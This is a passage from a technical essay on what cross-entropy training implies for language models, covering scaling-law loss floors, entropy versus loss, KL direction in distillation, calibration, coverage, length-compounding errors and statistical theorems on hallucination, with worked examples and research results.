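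| Chinchilla: 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| Unlimited parameters and data | 1.693 | 1.817 |

For a small model in the middle of the data, the formulas agree to within 0.001 nats, but their floors differ by 0.124 nats. Two curves that nearly coincide over the measured range can still have very different limits. The choice of fit also changes the estimate of how much the loss can still fall. Under the original fit, 12 per cent of Chinchilla's predicted loss is excess over the floor, compared with 8 per cent under the refit.

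Besiroglu and colleagues list several studies that relied on the original constants, including some of Epoch AI's own. Amram and colleagues also used the original floor of 1.69 to compute the learnable window for text. With the refit, the window shrinks from 8.68 to 8.55 nats, which makes no difference to their comparison with particle jets.

To compare these floors with the older estimates, we need the number of characters per token. The tokenisers that Scheibner and colleagues studied average between four and five. If Chinchilla's is in the same range, then

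| Floor | 4 characters per token | 5 characters per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1.69 nats per token | 0.61 bits per character | 0.49 |
| 1.82 nats per token | 0.66 | 0.52 |

The uncertainty about the tokeniser is larger than the difference between the two fits. Both floors are near the lower end of Shannon's range, but above the loss that DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base achieved on recent web pages. The model can score below both floors because the texts and context lengths differ, so a floor for one collection of text implies little about another.

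The standard error of the refitted floor is 0.03 nats. It is calculated assuming the formula is correct, and covers only the chance variation in which runs were sampled.

### What the constant does to the exponent

Some researchers leave E out and fit a pure power law, a straight line on logarithmic axes. The slope of that line isn't α. If the data are unlimited and L = E + A/N^α, then

$$-\frac{d\ln L}{d\ln N} = \alpha\,\frac{L-E}{L}$$

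The apparent exponent is the true one multiplied by the share of the loss that lies above the floor. This share shrinks as models grow, so the line bends. The result below uses Epoch AI's constants, where α is about 0.35.

| Parameters | Loss, unlimited data | Share above the floor | Apparent exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 3.59 | 49% | 0.17 |
| 100 million | 2.61 | 30% | 0.11 |
| 1 billion | 2.17 | 16% | 0.06 |
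| 10 billion | 1.98 | 8% | 0.03 |

A straight line through the second and third rows would predict a loss of 1.81 for the model with 10 billion parameters, which is below the floor of the curve that generated the numbers.

In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) measured the effect of leaving out the constant, using six Pythia models trained on 300 billion tokens each. Leaving it out changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and increased the fit's mean squared error almost tenfold. They expect that the exponent of 0.07 in an influential 2020 study of scaling laws is too low for the same reason.

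The mistake affects theory as well as forecasts. A popular explanation of scaling laws traces the exponent to power laws in language itself, such as the way word frequencies fall with rank. Barkeshli and colleagues tested this by training small transformers on random walks over a graph, in which each step moves to a randomly chosen neighbour of the current node. The graph had about 8,000 nodes with roughly 13 neighbours each, and neither it nor the walks contained any power law. The excess loss still fell as a power law. A theory that derives exponents from the statistics of text therefore has to match their exact values to be convincing, and an error of a factor of two in those values would make the comparison useless.

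### Is the asymptote an entropy?

In the random walk, each step is a choice among about 13 equally likely neighbours, so the floor is the entropy of that choice, about ln 13, or 2.6 nats, and a fitted constant can be checked against it. For text there is no known value to check against, and researchers disagree about what the constant measures.

The constant depends on which formula is fitted. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 117 models of up to 3.8 billion parameters on computer code and fitted two formulas to the same losses. The Chinchilla formula gave a constant of 0.2193. The Farseer formula, which lets the benefit of extra data depend on the size of the model, gave a constant of zero. Farseer also fitted better, with a mean error of 0.82 per cent against 1.03 for Chinchilla. On three larger runs kept out of the fit, Farseer's errors were between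 0.1 and 1.0 per cent, and Chinchilla's were between 1.7 and 3.5 per cent.

Luo and colleagues suggest that there may be no limit to what scaling can achieve on code. Their data can't settle this, because a formula can predict well over the range where people train models and still have the wrong limit. The lowest loss they measured was about 0.254, above both floors, and on the larger runs the formulas' predictions differed by less than 0.01. Farseer's predicted loss also approaches its floor of zero slowly. With unlimited data, it is still about 0.06 for a model with 100 billion parameters. A simpler reason to doubt a floor of zero is that code contains names, comments and arbitrary constants that nothing earlier in the file determines.

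The constant also depends on the models. Barkeshli and colleagues estimated a floor of 3.18 nats per token for educational web text, using shallow transformers with 50 tokens of context. Another set of their runs on such text gave 2.80, using two-layer models and 100 tokens of context. Each estimate is at best the entropy given that much context, plus whatever error remains when a shallow network becomes infinitely wide, so neither can be the entropy rate. The Chinchilla floors are lower partly because those models were deeper and had more context, but they can't be the entropy rate either, for the same reason.

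Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show that the uncertainty is wide even with modern models. They assumed that five families of models shared one floor on the web pages from August 2026, and the best fit was 0.317 nats per byte, or 0.46 bits. Floors between 0.260 and 0.352 fitted almost as well, though they had to exclude the top of this range because DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had already reached a loss of 0.334. One of their main conclusions depends on the chosen floor. At every positive floor they display, averaging several models removes a growing share of the excess loss as models get larger, but if the floor is zero, the share shrinks in all four families of public models.

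Hilberg raised the question of whether the entropy rate itself is zero. Even if it is, a perfect model would still have a positive loss on real documents unless they were fully predictable, because training loss is averaged over all positions in documents of finite length, including the openings, where there is little context. On Hilberg's curve, if the entropy of the next character is 1 bit after 100 characters, the total entropy of the first n characters is about 20√n bits. A document of 10,000 characters would then contain about 2,000 bits, an average of 0.2 bits per character.

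Barkeshli and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that the entropy of natural language has no intrinsic definition because there is no true generative model of language from which to compute it. Shannon treated English as a random process, but people don't write by drawing words from a distribution. Barkeshli and colleagues still use fitted floors as rough measures of complexity. The floors fall from 5.40 nats per token for text generated from a table of word-pair frequencies to 3.18 for real web pages, with text generated by small transformers in between.

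The entropy of text depends on how the distribution p is defined. Suppose p means "pick one of the trillion pages on the web at random". The entropy of a page is then at most log₂ 10¹², or about 40 bits, so for pages of 4,000 characters the floor on a model's loss is at most about 0.01 bits per character. A model could reach that floor only by storing the entire web. To get a floor near half a bit per character, p has to include pages that people might have written but didn't, and no collection of existing pages determines which of those to include or how probable they are. The upper bounds still hold in a weaker sense, as measurements of a model's loss on a particular set of new pages.

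## What the trained model's probabilities look like

Two models with the same loss can have very different faults. One might spread its probability slightly too widely at every word, while another matches the data almost perfectly but occasionally generates text no person would write. Cross-entropy training makes some of these faults more likely than others because it minimises forward KL and its penalty is logarithmic.

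### Forward and reverse KL

Forward KL penalises a model for giving too little probability to outcomes that occur in the data, while reverse KL penalises it for putting probability on outcomes that are rare or absent there. A model that matches the data distribution p exactly minimises both, so the choice between them matters mainly when the model can't match p.

The earlier weather model can't, because it treats two consecutive days as independent and its only parameter is θ, the probability of a sunny day. The table compares the data with the models that minimise each divergence.

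| Pair of days | Data | Forward KL (θ = 0.70) | Reverse KL (θ ≈ 0.77) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sunny | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Both rainy | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Each mixed pair | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Entropy (bits) | 1.571 | 1.763 | 1.543 |
| Loss on the data (bits) | 1.571 | 1.763 | 1.804 |

The reverse-KL model matches the most common pair and nearly ignores the rainy one. Textbooks call this behaviour mode-seeking, and they call the behaviour of forward KL mode-covering. The forward-KL model is more uncertain than the data, and the reverse-KL model is slightly less uncertain.

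*Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) shows that the two divergences have nearly the same gradient when the model is close to p. Here "close" means that the ratio q/p is near 1 for every token. A small average KL doesn't guarantee this, because large errors on rare tokens add little to it.

### Why entropy equals loss

In the forward-KL column of the table, the model's entropy equals its loss. Zucchet and Linderman prove that this holds on average for any softmax model at a stationary point, where the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters is zero.

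Let z be the model's scores in one context, and let Z be the sum of their exponentials, so that −ln q(k) = ln Z − z_k. Averaging this surprisal over p gives the loss, and averaging it over q gives the model's entropy. The term ln Z cancels in the difference:

$$H(p,q) - H(q) = \sum_k \big(q(k)-p(k)\big)\,z_k$$

Now multiply every score in every context by 1 + ε, which only requires rescaling the network's final layer. The slope of the loss with respect to each score is q(k) − p(k), so the slope with respect to ε, at ε = 0, is

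$$\frac{d}{d\varepsilon}H(p,q) = \sum_k \big(q(k)-p(k)\big)\,z_k$$

This is the same expression. At a stationary point its average over contexts c must be zero, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_c\big[H(q)\big] = \mathbb{E}_c\big[H(p,q)\big] = \mathbb{E}_c\big[H(p)\big] + \mathbb{E}_c\big[D(p\,\|\,q)\big]$$

If the model's average entropy were below its loss, the model would be overconfident, and scaling all its scores down slightly would lower the loss. If the entropy were above the loss, scaling the scores up slightly would lower the loss. When neither change helps, the two are equal, so the model's average entropy exceeds that of the data by exactly the model's excess loss. An imperfect model's probabilities are therefore too spread out on average.

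The proof doesn't require the model to be close to p, or the stationary point to be the best one, but both averages are over the training data. The overfitted model of eight words with counts 5, 2 and 1 satisfies the identity on its training sample, where its entropy and loss are both 1.30 bits. Its loss on new data is 1.59 bits, so it is too confident there. A penalty on large weights has the opposite effect. It keeps the scores below the size that would minimise the loss, which leaves the entropy above the training loss.

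### Tests on trained models

Developers usually stop training before the loss has stopped falling, so real models might not satisfy the identity. Zucchet and Linderman checked it on OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, at sizes from 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged entropy and loss over about two million tokens per model and found that the two were nearly equal at the end of pretraining at every size. The same was true of eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Larger models had lower losses and correspondingly lower entropies.

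After supervised fine-tuning, the identity no longer held on the pretraining data, but it did hold on the fine-tuning data. This agrees with the derivation, which applies only to data on which the model has reached a stationary point. The identity also held for the pretrained models on the fine-tuning data, which the derivation doesn't guarantee.

Zucchet and Linderman conclude that pretrained models tend to put too much probability on continuations outside the data distribution, rather than being overconfident about likely tokens. The identity doesn't establish that the misplaced probability falls outside the distribution. A language model's extra entropy could also come from dividing probability too evenly among reasonable words, just as the weather model is too spread out even though all four pairs of days occur in the data.

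Scheibner and colleagues had made a similar comparison in their study of long contexts. For three of their four models, average entropy and average code length agreed closely when the context was long. They warned that this agreement need not mean the models approximated the text well, and indeed poor models also satisfy the identity. The fourth model, Qwen3 8B, had code lengths that matched those of the others, but its entropy was consistently below its code length, so it was overconfident on these pages. Later training on other data could have caused this mismatch, just as fine-tuning broke the identity for OLMo 2.

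### Choosing the divergence in distillation

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model. Because the teacher's probabilities are available, developers can choose either direction of KL divergence, which they can't do in pretraining.

Zucchet and Linderman first studied the choice with a student consisting of a single softmax layer and a vocabulary of 64 words. When there were few contexts to learn, the student matched the teacher and the direction made almost no difference. With more contexts, forward KL always left the student with a higher entropy than the teacher. Reverse KL usually left it with a lower one, but this reversed when there were too many contexts to fit or the teacher was too uncertain. Writing q for the student and p for the teacher, the reason is visible in

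$$D(q\,\|\,p) = -\sum_k q(k)\log p(k) - H(q)$$

Minimising the first term concentrates the student's distribution q on the words the teacher considers most probable, and minimising the second spreads q over more words. If the teacher's distribution is nearly uniform, the first term hardly depends on q, so the second dominates.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text on which it is compared with the teacher, and most such methods use reverse KL. Either choice could explain the resulting students' low entropy. To separate the two in their larger experiments, Zucchet and Linderman tried all four combinations, training a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters on maths problems with each of three larger teachers. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, whoever wrote the text. Letting the student write the text raised entropy by a third to a half as much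 as the choice of divergence changed it. Each combination had only one run per teacher, but the direction of the effect was the same for all three teachers.

Higher entropy can hurt accuracy on long solutions, which have many places to go wrong. When the students sampled from their unmodified probabilities, forward KL reduced accuracy on the MATH500 maths problems. But at a temperature of 0.6, which concentrates the probabilities on likely tokens, all twelve students scored between 43.0 and 46.3 per cent, above the original model's 42.9. Much of the apparent damage may therefore have come from the spread of the probabilities rather than from what the students had learned.

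In self-distillation, the teacher is the student itself, or a recent copy, with extra information in its prompt, such as a correct solution. This information lowers the teacher's entropy. The student learns to imitate the more confident teacher and then becomes the basis of the next teacher, so the loss of entropy can compound. When Zucchet and Linderman trained Olmo 3 7B this way on chemistry questions, using reverse KL made the model's entropy collapse. A divergence halfway between forward and reverse KL prevented the collapse, but only if the teacher was a slowly moving average of past students rather than the current student.

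### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 70 per cent of the answers to which it gives 70 per cent probability should be right. Having average entropy equal to average loss is a much weaker property. Suppose a model answers half of a set of yes-or-no questions with 90 per cent confidence and is right 88 per cent of the time. It answers the other half with 60 per cent confidence and is right 71 per cent of the time. Its average entropy and average loss are both 0.72 bits, yet it is slightly overconfident on the first half and clearly underconfident on the second. Rescaling all the scores by the same factor to correct the second half would make the first half more overconfident.

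A model is calibrated only if a wider set of adjustments also fails to lower its loss. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) prove that a model's confidence in its top answers is calibrated exactly when no remapping of its confidence levels would lower its loss. If a model is right 60 per cent of the time when it is 70 per cent confident, changing 70 to 60 lowers its loss on those questions by about 0.023 nats on average. They argue that pretraining should make such adjustments if they are easy for the model to learn. This is an assumption about training, and only part of the argument has been proved.

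For open questions, the relevant probability is that of an answer's meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" should count together. To adjust their combined probability, the model has to predict, before writing a word, how likely it is to give that answer. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by drawing 50 responses to each question, grouping those that meant the same, and taking the largest group's share of responses as the model's confidence. In more than 650 evaluations on trivia and maths, base models, which have only had pretraining, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly. Even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated.

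Calibration often failed in maths when the models reasoned step by step. A model that needs to work through a problem can't predict its final answer in advance, so the mechanism no longer applies. Base models became underconfident. On school maths problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up a much smaller share of their responses.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B and found that the base model and a version fine-tuned with cross-entropy were better calibrated than one trained further with direct preference optimisation. This fits the theory, because direct preference optimisation learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses and doesn't minimise a proper score.

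In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured the combined effect of post-training on six models, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They sorted the probabilities of all the answer options into ten ranges and averaged the gap between stated probability and observed frequency. The table gives this calibration error in percentage points and accuracy in per cent. The tuned models used their chat format.

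| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | Error, base | Error, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 69.1 | 6.6 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 | 79.3 | 5.7 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 | 73.0 | 4.3 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 | 83.2 | 4.0 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 | 58.1 | 6.2 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 | 74.5 | 10.3 | 24.5 |

Every tuned model was more accurate and worse calibrated. The chat format contributed less than three points of the average increase of 15.8, and the tuning caused the rest. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the models whether an answer was correct, the models gave "true" a probability about 16 points higher if the answer appeared as their own than if the same answer appeared as the user's. Presenting the model's answer as the user's therefore improves calibration without retraining.

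*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes part of the problem to what developers measure. Most benchmarks give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a guess is always worth making. The same incentive made the penalty 1 − q(x) improper.

### What a small excess loss permits

Suppose a model behaves exactly like p except that a fraction e of its responses are ones p never produces. Every response in the data then has 1 − e times its true probability, so the excess loss is

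$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{(1-e)\,p(x)} = -\ln(1-e)$$

The table shows how little this costs, assuming 500 tokens per response.

| Share of responses p never produces | Excess, nats per response | Excess, nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.00002 |
| 10% | 0.105 | 0.0002 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.0014 |

The standard error of Epoch AI's estimate of the Chinchilla floor was 0.03 nats per token, about twenty times the last figure in the table, so comparing a model's loss with such a floor couldn't reveal the fault even if half of its responses were of this kind. The loss is also the same whether these responses are random characters or fluent instructions for wrecking a server. False statements that people do write are a separate matter, because p produces them. The reverse KL of all these models is infinite.

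The formula also gives the worst case. In the proof of Gibbs' inequality, the first step shows that −D is at most the logarithm of the total probability the model puts on outcomes that can occur. Rearranged, this means that the share of outputs p never produces is at most

$$1-e^{-D(p\,\|\,q)}$$

with D in nats. An excess of 0.01 nats per response therefore guarantees that at most 1 per cent of responses are of this kind.

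Pinsker's inequality extends the guarantee to outputs of every sort. For any set A of possible responses, such as those containing an arithmetic mistake,

$$\big|p(A)-q(A)\big| \le \sqrt{\tfrac12\,D(p\,\|\,q)}$$

An excess of 0.01 nats per response limits the difference to 7.1 percentage points. Some models come very close to this limit. If people answer a question "yes" half the time and the model does so 57 per cent of the time, the excess is almost exactly 0.01 nats. The largest difference over all sets A is called the total variation distance. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that this distance equals the largest possible drop in average quality when someone scores each response between 0 and 1.

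Both guarantees depend on the excess over the whole response, which is usually far too large for them to be useful. Pinsker's inequality becomes useless once the excess reaches 2 nats, or 0.004 nats per token over 500 tokens. Under Epoch AI's refit, Chinchilla's predicted excess was about 0.16 nats per token, or 80 nats over the same length. A model with that much excess may still write well, but its loss doesn't guarantee that it will.

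### When the model continues its own text

The identity between entropy and loss applies to contexts from the data. When a model generates text, it conditions on its own earlier tokens, and its entropy can be quite different. Suppose a model has an entropy of 3 nats per token, except that one response in a hundred is a string of random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Those responses have an entropy of 10.8 nats per token. They raise the average entropy over all generated text by about 0.08 nats per token but raise the loss by at most 0.00002.

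Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, used a mixture of this kind to prove that a small excess loss only weakly constrains the entropy of long outputs. They also observed the effect in GPT-2, which had a perplexity of 23.7 on real text, while the entropy of its long generations corresponded to a perplexity of 61.2. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) starts from their bound.

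Making models larger has barely reduced the problem for prose. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) had base models of up to 72 billion parameters continue the opening of a text, up to 1,024 tokens in total. On real continuations, the loss per token stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on. On the models' own continuations of Wikipedia articles and stories, entropy rose steadily, at a similar rate in large and small models. The gap between entropy and loss shrank roughly as the −0.05 power of model size, so a model ten times larger has a gap only about 11 per cent smaller. For code, the exponent was about −0.3, so the same increase in size about halves the gap.

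Cao and colleagues suggest that rare tokens cause the drift. A model must give some probability to words that appear only once in its training data, and when it generates one, it has had little training on what comes next. In their simplified theory, the chance of generating such a word falls as the training set size to the power 1/α − 1, where α describes how quickly word frequencies fall with rank. Prose has α close to 1, which gives an exponent close to zero, while code has α of about 1.5, which gives about −1/3. The match with the measured exponents is encouraging, though it rests on three datasets.

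Developers usually deal with the drift by truncation, never sampling the least likely tokens. This lowers entropy but raises the loss, because real text sometimes contains those tokens. Instruction tuning also lowers entropy and raises the loss, and entropy was too low in the largest tuned models Cao and colleagues studied.

In principle, a different adjustment avoids the trade-off. Braverman and colleagues raise the probability of every whole text to the same power, rescale the results to sum to 1, and choose the power that minimises the loss. The entropy of generated text then equals the loss on real text, by the same argument that proved the identity for single tokens. But the rescaling requires a sum over all possible texts. Cao and colleagues prove that a faster method exists if one can train a second model to predict the entropy of what follows any partial text, but this is still impractical.

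### Coverage

Many systems don't use a model's first response. They draw N responses and keep the best one according to some check, such as running a program against its tests. This is called best-of-N sampling, and it works if good responses are not too rare. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure this with the coverage profile, the share of the data to which the model gives at most 1/N of the true probability:

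$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr_{x\sim p}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\ge N\right]$$

A low value is provably necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to match the quality of the data, up to constant factors in N.

The KL divergence is the average of ln(p/q), while coverage records how often that quantity is large. A low average limits coverage only weakly:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \le \frac{D(p\,\|\,q)}{\ln N-1}$$

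The bound is 0.34 for a KL divergence of 2 nats and a thousand samples. At 80 nats the bound is far above 1, so it is uninformative.

Coverage can be much better than this. In the earlier example, maximum likelihood gives probability zero to a word with a true probability of 0.001, so the KL divergence is infinite. But only one outcome in a thousand is affected, so if the other words are roughly right, Cov_N is 0.001 however large N is.

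Chen and colleagues show that maximum likelihood favours good coverage more generally. If the model gives a training example 1/N of its true probability, its log-likelihood on that example is ln N lower than p's. A model with many such examples is therefore unlikely to have the highest likelihood. The resulting bound on coverage does not depend explicitly on the length of the text, whereas the KL divergence can grow in proportion to length. The theorem assumes that the model family contains p. In their experiments on finding paths through graphs, longer sequences raised the final KL divergence but left coverage unchanged. During training, KL kept falling while coverage sometimes got worse, and for large N coverage better predicted whether any of N attempts succeeded.

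A model with good coverage can still produce bad outputs. The model in which 1 per cent of responses are ones p never produces has perfect coverage for every N of 2 or more, because every real response keeps at least 99 per cent of its probability. Best-of-N sampling with a reliable check discards the bad responses, but a person who takes the first response gets a bad one 1 per cent of the time.

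### Errors that grow with length

If the model family contains p, errors at successive tokens need not build up and make long outputs worse than short ones. Rohatgi and colleagues quote a bound for finite model families. With n training examples, the squared Hellinger distance between the trained model's distribution over whole outputs and that of the data is, with high probability, at most a constant times the logarithm of the family's size, divided by n. Sequence length doesn't appear in the bound.

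The result fails when no model in the family is exactly right. Suppose that people choose between two words with equal probability at each of 1,000 positions, and that the family contains two models. The first matches p except on one prompt in a thousand, where it gives every correct token a hundredth of its true probability. The second gives the two words probabilities of 54.5 and 45.5 per cent at every position on every prompt.

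| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Excess loss per text | 0.001 · 1,000 · ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats | 1,000 · 0.0041 ≈ 4.1 nats |
| Error in the outputs | Serious, on 1 prompt in 1,000 | Slight at each token, on every prompt |

With enough data, maximum likelihood selects the second model. Its texts use the favoured word about 545 times instead of 500, so someone counting words could tell them from human texts about 92 per cent of the time. The first model is indistinguishable from people on 999 prompts out of 1,000, but log loss adds a penalty for every token in its rare failed responses, even though each response counts as a failure only once.

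Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this kind of loss can occur even when no model assigns very small probabilities. If the best model in the family has a squared Hellinger distance of ε² from the data, next-token training can choose one whose squared distance is of order ε² times the length, up to the maximum possible value. They also show that replacing the logarithm doesn't solve the problem, because any method that fits each position in turn can have an error proportional to length, at least if the model has separate parameters for each position. Their example for this second result uses a family whose best model has an error of only 2^(−H) for texts of length H, so H times that error is still negligible for long texts. Whether the same limit applies to families with larger errors is still open.

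The data contain enough information to avoid the problem. The ρ-estimator compares whole texts under pairs of models and replaces the logarithm with a bounded function, so one text to which a model gives very low probability can't outweigh many that it predicts well. Its error is at most a constant multiple of the best model's error, regardless of text length, plus a term that vanishes as the data grow. But it has to search over pairs of models, which is impractical for large networks. For a simple family in which the scores are linear in the parameters, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can come close to that guarantee.

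## What it means to trust the data

The guarantees for generated text are all about how close a model is to the data distribution p, and they hold whether or not the texts drawn from p are true. Cross-entropy measures the model against p as the trusted distribution, so a model with no excess loss repeats the errors in the data as often as they occur there.

### Errors become targets

Suppose a fifth of the texts that answer a certain question give the same wrong answer. The best model gives that answer a probability of 0.2, and its loss is the entropy of the answers, 0.72 bits. A model that knows better and gives the true answer a probability of 0.99 has a loss of

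$$0.8\log_2\frac{1}{0.99} + 0.2\log_2\frac{1}{0.01} \approx 1.34 \text{ bits}$$

Nearly all of this comes from the wrong texts, because the logarithm is so sensitive to low-probability outcomes. Further training on the same data would lower the second model's confidence in the truth from 99 to 80 per cent.

Always choosing the most probable answer would give the correct one here, but only because most of the texts are right. If 60 per cent of them repeated a misconception, the most probable answer would be that misconception.

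A model can reach a lower loss if the context shows where a text comes from. Suppose half of the texts are from an encyclopedia that gives the wrong answer 2 per cent of the time, and half are from a forum that gives it 38 per cent of the time. The overall share of wrong answers is still a fifth. But a model that can tell the two sources apart has a minimum loss of 0.55 bits instead of 0.72, because information about the source lowers the entropy of the answer. Training therefore favours learning to tell the sources apart. A user can then phrase the question like an encyclopedia entry and get the wrong answer only 2 per cent of the time.

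This works only if the clue comes before the answer and the sources differ in reliability. If both sources were wrong a fifth of the time, knowing the source would not change the prediction. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) suggests that training data with metadata such as web addresses would give users more control over which source a model imitates, but warns that the metadata could be fake or mislabelled. If a tenth of the pages with the encyclopedia's address were really forum posts, the probability of the wrong answer would rise from 2 to 5.6 per cent.

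### False statements from true data

A language model would still make false statements even if its training data contained no errors. Researchers call plausible falsehoods hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

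Suppose p consists of equally common true statements of 1,000 people's birthdays, and the training data include the statements for 800 of those people. The model has the names of the other 200 but no way to infer their birthdays, so its expected loss on them is lowest if it spreads its probability evenly over the 365 possible dates. This is the best available forecast of what a text will say, but when the model generates text, it draws one date from the forecast and presents it as fact, and that date is wrong 364 times out of 365. About a fifth of the statements it generates are therefore false, even though all the statements in its training data were true.

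Kalai and colleagues generalise this by reducing the generation of valid text to a classification problem. They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that p produces only valid ones. The classifier has to tell the two apart on a test in which half of the texts are samples from p and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model q can serve as the classifier, by accepting a text if q(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. If err is the share of the model's own output that is false, and err_class is its error rate as a classifier, then

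$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here δ is the difference between the probability that the model gives to all the accepted texts together and their probability under p.

The proof is most direct in the 2026 version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. It treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake, accepted errors and rejected valid texts, separately. Each accepted error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, at least twice as much. If the rejected valid texts have a total probability of b under p, they make up b/2 of the test. The model must give all rejected texts, valid or not, a total probability of at least b − δ. At most |V|/|E| of this can be on valid texts, because the model gives each rejected text a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest is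 on errors. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

In the birthday example there are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 errors. The model gives each birthday it has seen a probability of 1/1,000 and each statement about the other 200 people a probability of 1/365,000, just below the threshold. The classifier therefore rejects 200 true statements, a tenth of the test, and makes no other mistakes. Since δ is zero, the bound is 0.2 − 0.003 = 0.197, and the model's actual error rate is 0.199.

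### Why calibration matters

The bound is useful only if δ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that cross-entropy training makes δ small, for much the same reason that it makes a model's average entropy equal its loss. If we multiply the probabilities of all accepted texts by a factor s, then rescale all probabilities to sum to 1, the slope of the loss at s = 1 has size δ. So if δ isn't zero, a simple adjustment would lower the loss. Once a flexible model has finished training, no such adjustment should remain.

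This argument concerns the expected loss on p, whereas training lowers the loss on a sample. A lookup table that only repeats the 800 birthdays in its training data never states a false one. Its accepted texts have a total probability of 1 under the table but 0.8 under p, so δ is 0.2 and the bound is negative. A model that always answers "I don't know" also avoids errors. Both have a very high loss on new text, and the lookup table's loss is infinite.

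Adding "I don't know" to the training data doesn't solve the problem. Suppose people in the data who are asked for someone's birthday say "I don't know" 30 per cent of the time. The model with the lowest expected loss will also say it 30 per cent of the time. But those answers reflect gaps in the writers' knowledge, which differ from the gaps in the model's.

For facts without any pattern, such as birthdays, one can estimate the error rate from the training data alone. Take any example out of the dataset. If its fact appears nowhere else, then it would have been new to a model trained on the rest. The share of examples whose fact appears exactly once is therefore an estimate of how often the next example will contain an unseen fact. Alan Turing devised this estimator, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used it to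 derive an earlier form of the theorem, without prompts or the option of abstaining. In the newer form, if sr is the share of facts seen once, N is the number of training examples and each question has at least m wrong answers, then with probability of at least 99 per cent

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

If a fifth of birthdays appear once and δ is zero, the bound is 18 per cent for 100 million examples and 8 per cent for a million. The theorem assumes that the right answers are random and independent of one another, and that each fact can be written in only one way.

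Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, which fits the theory, because each capital appears many times in the data. References to books and articles fit less well. Authors publicise their work, so most titles should appear more than once, yet invented references are a well-known problem. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way of storing titles. The classification bound covers poor models too. For example, a trigram model uses only the previous two words, so it can't determine whether "out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind". If half of the sentences are about a woman and half about a man, it gets at least half of them wrong, however much error-free text it trains on.

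### Replies to the theorem

Even if calibration leads to false statements, giving it up isn't enough to prevent them, as Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation*. In the Kalai–Vempala framework, the risk of false statements depends on how much probability the model assigns to statements outside its training data, and a badly calibrated model can still assign them a lot. More data alone doesn't help either, as long as the model keeps producing new statements.

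Das and Srivastava also point out that the framework has no independent notion of truth. A "fact" is any statement that p can produce, so a widespread myth on the web would count as one.

That framework also assumes that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) object in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that this leaves almost no room for discovery, since nearly all unseen statements are then false. They assume instead that the data make some unseen statements much more plausible than others. Discoveries have to come from the probability a model gives to unseen statements, which also produces hallucinations. If a tenth of the plausible candidates that a model proposes are true, it makes one discovery for every nine errors. The researchers trained models to propose chemical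 formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences, then checked the proposals against results published after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Models whose training data had a larger share of facts seen once made more discoveries.

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, reach a stronger conclusion by limiting the model's memory. Suppose the model has to judge which of a vast number of plausible claims are facts, and its training data are perfect, with no facts missing. If it lacks the space to store all the facts exactly, the best strategy under logarithmic loss is to give high confidence to some false claims rather than to abstain or forget.

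### Curation as a choice of distribution

Developers don't have to accept the distribution that a web crawl gives them. They filter out some documents, remove duplicates and repeat sources they consider good. All of these steps give each text x a weight w(x), and the model then trains on

$$p_w(x) = \frac{w(x)\,p(x)}{\sum_{x'} w(x')\,p(x')}$$

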